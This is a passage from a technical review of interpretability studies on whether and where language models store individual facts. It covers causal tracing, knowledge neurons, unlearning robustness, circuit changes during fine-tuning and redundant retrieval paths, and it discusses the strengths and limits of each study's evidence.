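Overriding a fact is enough to change the model's answer, but not to remove the old one. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that location matters more for removal, provided that the locating method identifies the right components. They argue that causal tracing, which scores components by their effect on the final answer, favours those that extract a fact from the residual stream over those that put it there.

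They therefore looked for the MLP layers that supply the fact. For one task, which covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, they trained classifiers to read the sport from the model's activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so they first found the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components.

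The team fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B so that the models would name a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They compared this with training the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random, and with training the whole model. All the edits used the same sentence format, so the researchers also tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to the supplying layers carried over well to these questions, with the models choosing the new sport at least 40 percentage points more often than after the other edits.

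They also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the supplying layers. In the models edited with causal tracing, classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. These results are much stronger evidence of overriding than the Elon Musk example.

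The classifier result partly follows from the design, because the researchers had used classifiers to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and retraining results do not have this problem, but the retraining test was informative for only one task. In another task, the researchers gave every player of one sport a new sport, so relearning the original sport for half of them revealed it for the rest. On CounterFact, the old answers did not return with any method, though the multiple-choice advantage also held there.

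Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they think locating knowledge can still be useful. The two studies measured success differently, and ROME can score 99% on Hase and colleagues' test even if the old answer survives elsewhere in the model. The later LACUNA experiments with planted personal details support Guo and colleagues' view, since restricting a simple method to the correct weights made removal much more lasting.

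### Locations that change during training

ROME calculates its change to the weights in one step. Fine-tuning changes them gradually, so the components that matter at the start may not be the ones that matter later. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026). Throughout training, they repeated circuit discovery, a search for the connections between components that a task depends on.

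The circuits changed even when the researchers trained Mistral on examples it already answered correctly. Connections involving attention usually changed more than those involving MLPs. On two factual datasets, the total change was about 1.2 for attention and 0.4 for MLPs on the paper's scale, but on a task about gendered pronouns, MLP connections changed slightly more. Some of the measured change may be noise, since attention circuits for arithmetic from two random samples of the same data had a rank correlation of only about 0.45.

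The researchers then trained only the 800 components that circuit discovery had picked out beforehand. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components. The benefit seems to come from training fewer weights, whichever they are. The experiment is weaker evidence about preserving other abilities, because accuracy on OpenBookQA, the set of science questions the model was supposed to keep answering, stayed around 25% in a follow-up with different numbers of components. Guessing among four options would give the same accuracy.

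Factual knowledge was a partial exception. The table compares unlearning biological knowledge with unlearning induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. "Forgotten" is the error rate on the material to unlearn, and "retained" is accuracy on OpenBookQA, both in percent.

| Components trained | Biology: forgotten | Biology: retained | Induction: forgotten | Induction: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
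| All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Located before training | 73.6 | 45.7 | 95.5 | 36.7 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage in biology to MLP circuits, which move less, so an old location stays useful for longer. But the advantage over random components is only about two points, so locating even a slow-moving circuit evidently doesn't help much here.

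In one experiment, researchers found the circuit after ordinary fine-tuning, then returned to the original model and trained only those components. Results on arithmetic and OpenBookQA improved substantially. Which components are trained does seem to matter, but identifying them this way requires fine-tuning the model first.

A static search would probably miss such changes if the weight vectors barely moved, as with DPO in GPT-2.

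### Consequences for static methods

Static methods face the same problem of evidence, because researchers check their results by changing the weights they find. Wang and Veitch's criticism applies less to the search for "CEO" than to most others, because zeroing a key involves no optimisation and the researchers zeroed random keys in the same way. The noise in the ConceptVectors test wasn't optimised either. The criticism applies more to PISCES, since it uses the same features to select value vectors and to edit them, and the researchers tune the strength of the edit. Its results would be more convincing if they were compared with equally well-tuned edits to other value vectors.

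Because the choice of layer mattered so much in Hase and colleagues' analysis, the CEO study especially needs a comparison with random keys from the same layers. Guo and colleagues' retraining test could then help show whether the names were gone. If a model with zeroed keys was retrained on the chief executives of 250 companies and could then name those of the other 250, the other names must still have been in its weights.

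## Is one piece of knowledge stored in one place?

Researchers searching for a fact or concept usually assume that it is stored in one place. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) explicitly assumes that the neurons responsible for a fact stay the same in different contexts. Several studies have tested this by changing the wording of a question, its format, or the layers available to the model.

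### Five wordings of the same fact

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, took 1,000 facts from CounterFact and used a language model to reword the prompts, giving five wordings per fact. They applied three locating methods to GPT-J and measured how much the results overlapped between each pair of wordings of the same fact. The overlap was 37.3% for knowledge neurons, 32.7% for the top three layers from causal tracing, and 7.2% for circuits. The researchers conclude that individual facts cannot be localised.

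The overlap for knowledge neurons is far above chance, even if it sounds low. The method found about 15 of GPT-J's 458,752 neurons per prompt, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.003% on average. The method evidently finds something that the wordings share. The causal tracing result is less impressive, since two random choices of three layers out of 28 would overlap by about 11% on average.

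Their control experiment looks more damaging, but its figures show only how often the right answer's probability fell, not by how much. Zeroing the located neurons lowered it in 72.4% of cases, while zeroing random neurons lowered it in 82.6%. Zeroing a random neuron might lower the probability only slightly, and in Dai and colleagues' BERT experiments the located neurons had a much larger effect than the comparison neurons.

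Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured consistency differently. Of all the neurons found for any wording of a fact, they calculated the share found for more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the researchers' threshold for this share under each of three locating methods, compared with 42% in GPT-2. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but even the facts above it in Llama 3 had an average share of only 16 to 19%.

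For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons found for one wording barely affected the others (a score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity. Erasing neurons that scored highly and evenly across wordings gave a score of 0.30 and raised perplexity by only 9%. The wordings therefore seem to share some important neurons, which a search with one wording can miss.

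Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons belong to a query rather than a fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the query's own neurons became less active, while the neurons for other wordings hardly changed. This is only weak evidence for their proposal. Attention supplies much of the MLPs' input, so disrupting it should affect active neurons most, whether or not attention selects them.

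### Facts or patterns of words?

A more basic objection is that the located neurons may not hold facts at all. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to the grammatical choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. In BERT, the method identified the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It identified another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". The method localised grammar about as easily as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers.

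Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect both the grammatical rule and which words tend to occur together. Silencing the located neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases.

The same study tested whether ROME edits carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when the sentence began with "Ottawa", it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which they don't count as knowledge because the patterns don't carry over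 to equivalent statements.

The grammar result shows that finding a few influential neurons does not establish that they store a fact. The failed edits are harder to interpret because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A" (the reversal curse). If a model learns the two directions separately, an edit to one should leave the other intact, so the failures could mean that the model stores the fact more than once. Whether each separately stored direction counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

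Replies to this criticism differ in how much of the original idea they keep. Chen and colleagues keep knowledge neurons but tie them to queries. *The Knowledge Microscope* replaces neurons with features, arguing that a neuron often mixes unrelated facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) rejects the storage interpretation. It applies Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons each appear in the results for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers are as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. The paper argues that these neurons promote function words and control whether a fact supplied by attention gets through. The test is small, and the paper leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

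### The same fact in different question formats

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) varies the format in which a model has to use a fact, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments. If all formats use the same stored fact, a model that learns the capital of France in one format should also be able to use it in any other format it can handle.

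The researchers tested this with 230 facts at 105 points during the training of OLMo 3 7B. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the fact had not appeared in the second format by the expected point, compared with 50.3% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model hadn't mastered the format, since the researchers considered a model competent in a format once it reliably answered just 25% of the facts in it.

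They then looked for the parameters behind each combination of fact and format. For each one, they trained a mask to select a small set of neurons and attention heads that met three conditions:

1. Removing the set makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
2. Restoring the set's activations brings back the answer when placeholders replace the subject in the prompt.
3. Neither intervention affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

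In OLMo 2 7B, removing a set reduced accuracy on countries' official languages by 29 to 89% in its own format, depending on the format, and by no more than 8% in other formats. Restoring the activations recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy. The pattern was similar in a larger OLMo 2 model and two Gemma 2 models.

This is good evidence that part of what a model needs to answer a question is specific to the format. The formats could still have a shared store, because the training penalised masks for selecting anything that other formats needed. The selected components might connect a shared fact to a particular kind of answer. Elhelo and colleagues found more overlap for formats in which the model judges or selects an answer than for those in which it produces one.

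Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, made Gemma 2 9B less dependent on any one set. Removing a format's own set reduced accuracy by 20 to 72% for direct answers but by 12 to 30% with reasoning. Removing another format's most damaging set reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11 to 31% with reasoning. Reasoning apparently uses several sets, so an unlearning method that passes a test of direct questions may leave the fact available to a model that reasons first.

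### When does the model add a newly learned fact?

In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, the model adds facts about a subject as it reads the subject's name. It could instead look up the fact at the last token, just before answering. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, using facts they had taught models by fine-tuning.

Activation patching, which overwrites internal values with those from another run, can't show whether attention brought a fact from the name or the model looked it up at the last token. Suppose a researcher copies the residual stream at the last token from layer 20 of the fine-tuned model into the original model, and the right answer appears. The copied vector includes the results of both processes up to layer 20, so the fact could have come from either. Copying the original model's stream into the fine-tuned model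 erases both contributions, but the later layers still have fine-tuned weights and might supply the fact again.

Dynamic weight grafting switches weights instead. As the model processes the prompt token by token, the researchers choose whether to use the original or the fine-tuned weights for each token. For "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", they can use the fine-tuned weights while the model processes "Brad Pitt" and the original weights for the rest. Later tokens can still attend to what the fine-tuned weights computed at the name. Weight patching, by contrast, changes a component's weights for the whole prompt.

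The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 1.1 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL on about 10,000 short texts covering 1,000 invented facts about films and actors. They counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's top five predictions. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them at all other positions recovered almost none.

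In some cases, either position was enough. The last token alone worked much better in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL could also often answer when only the last token used the original weights, but the other models almost never could. Different models can therefore retrieve the same kind of fact by different routes.

Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to find out which components mattered at the last token. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders. The first model learned the form of the task but not the reversed facts used in the test. Swapping weights between the two models showed that, in Gemma and Llama, most of what was specific to the tested facts was in attention's output matrix and the MLPs of the last quarter of the layers. This gives late MLPs a larger role than Geva and colleagues' knockout experiments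 did.

Much of this evidence comes from intensive training on repetitive text. Each route alone was weaker with gentler training, and also when the researchers trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about real films and paraphrases of those articles. In the Wikipedia experiment, the two positions together still recovered nearly full accuracy. Like weight patching, grafting can't locate facts that both models already have.

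### Several sets of layers can produce the answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied facts that models had learned in ordinary training. They wanted to know which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the procedure works as follows:

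1. Freeze the residual stream at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer, so that all later layers receive the same vector. Find the earliest layer where the model still answers "German".
2. Starting from the embedding, pass each chosen layer's output directly to a later layer, skipping as many as possible. Give the skipped layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Continue up to the layer found in step 1.
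3. Repeat the search without that upper limit to look for an alternative path.

The table gives averages for 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model. Path length includes the embedding as one step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: first path | Llama 3.1 8B: alternative | Qwen3 8B: first path | Qwen3 8B: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
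| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also produced a working path. The number of paths may be higher, because the search takes the longest possible jump each time and doesn't test every combination.

The claim that retrieval is non-contiguous fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of first paths skipped at least one layer, while in Llama two thirds of first paths used every layer up to the end point. As with causal tracing, a layer can matter without storing part of the fact.

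Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether models use the alternative paths in normal runs. The depth of these paths depends on the method. When the skipped layers received earlier activations from the same path instead of those for Bill Gates, the average end point in Llama moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73. The researchers suggest that edits could succeed away from the traced location because the answer depends on several steps, and an edit may work at any of them.

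### Pooling many questions of one kind

Huang and colleagues argue that abilities can be localised even if single facts can't. They first compared pairs of prompts such as "provides the correct answer for 1+1=?" and "programs Python code for 1+1=?". The neurons for the two prompts in a pair overlapped by 15.6%. A stricter measure, which counts only neurons common to every prompt of one type, gave an overlap of 7.3% for calculation and 8.6% for programming. This suggests that prompts of one type share a small core of neurons.

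The researchers then averaged each neuron's attribution score over hundreds of questions and kept the neurons with extreme averages, which they call commonality neurons. When they split 1,600 school maths problems in half, the commonality neurons found for each half in Llama 2 7B overlapped by 96.42%, although these neurons made up only 0.14% of all MLP neurons.

High overlap between two halves of a large sample is partly a result of averaging, because the halves have similar averages for almost any stable quantity, including responses to the question format. Comparisons between datasets are more informative. The maths neurons overlapped by 92% with those for another maths dataset, 40% with those for classifying emotions and 15% with those for code, so they are not simply neurons that matter for all text.

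However, the effects of erasing them were not very specific. Removing the maths neurons reduced accuracy on emotions by 16 percentage points, slightly more than the 14 points lost after removing the emotion neurons. The model scored zero on the maths problems before the erasure, so the experiment couldn't show whether it lost any mathematical ability. Huang and colleagues have shown that pooling gives a more repeatable set of neurons, but not that each set corresponds to one ability.

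### One neuron for Barack Obama

The strongest evidence for a single location concerns people and places rather than individual facts about them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", named by analogy with the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that stands for one person. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts about different attributes of the entity and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of its name.

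In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, the chosen neuron had a similarly selective effect.

The researchers also replaced names with the letter X, gave X the average representation of an entity, and switched on one entity's neuron. For 109 questions that the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. Most misspellings of Obama's name that they tested led to the same neuron. Acronyms and names in other languages gave similar results in other examples.

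Multiplying by −3, like reversing an attention head's output, is a harsher intervention than ablation. The researchers also tuned the activation strength separately for each entity in the second test, which may have improved the results. The causal effects were weaker in the other six models. Still, the contrast with the wrong neurons is large.

Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points, which fits the evidence for distributed storage. One early-layer neuron can help the model recognise Obama, while many other weights supply his birthplace, his wife's name and his former job. The ConceptVectors benchmark would have missed these neurons because it includes value vectors only from the middle and upper layers.

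### What redundancy does to each test

Suppose two groups of neurons, A and B, can each produce the answer "Dublin". The answer has a probability of 0.8 if at least one group is active and 0.1 if neither is. Ablating either group alone doesn't change the probability, so each looks irrelevant, but ablating both lowers it by 0.7.

If a researcher instead corrupts the prompt so that both groups are inactive, restoring either one raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8. The researcher would then conclude that the fact has two locations, after finding none with single ablations. Weight grafting behaves like restoration here, so Nief and colleagues also tested the model without the fine-tuned weights at both positions.

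Some groups of neurons act roughly as backups for one another, storing the same fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) calls them degenerate knowledge neurons and suggests that each group may also store other facts. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), Chen, Cao and colleagues found that silencing some of a fact's groups in GPT-2 reduced the answer's probability by 9.32% on average, while silencing all of them reduced it by 55.60%. They selected groups partly for their ability to produce the answer alone, so these figures show that backups exist but not how common they are.

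Training a mask can search many combinations of neurons at once, but the result depends on the training goal. If the goal is to keep the fewest neurons that still produce "Dublin", the mask can keep just A or B, but if the goal is to stop the model from giving that answer, the mask has to remove both.

If A and B each contain a value vector close to the embedding of "Dublin", a static search can find both, but it can't show which one the model uses or whether there are other backups. If the knowledge is spread across many weight vectors, the search may not find it. Suppose a concept's direction is an equal mixture of n perpendicular weight vectors. Each then has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with the concept, which is 0.14 for 50 vectors and 0.03 for 1,000. At 0.03, the 1,000 relevant vectors would be lost among thousands of accidental matches in a model the size of OPT-6.7B.
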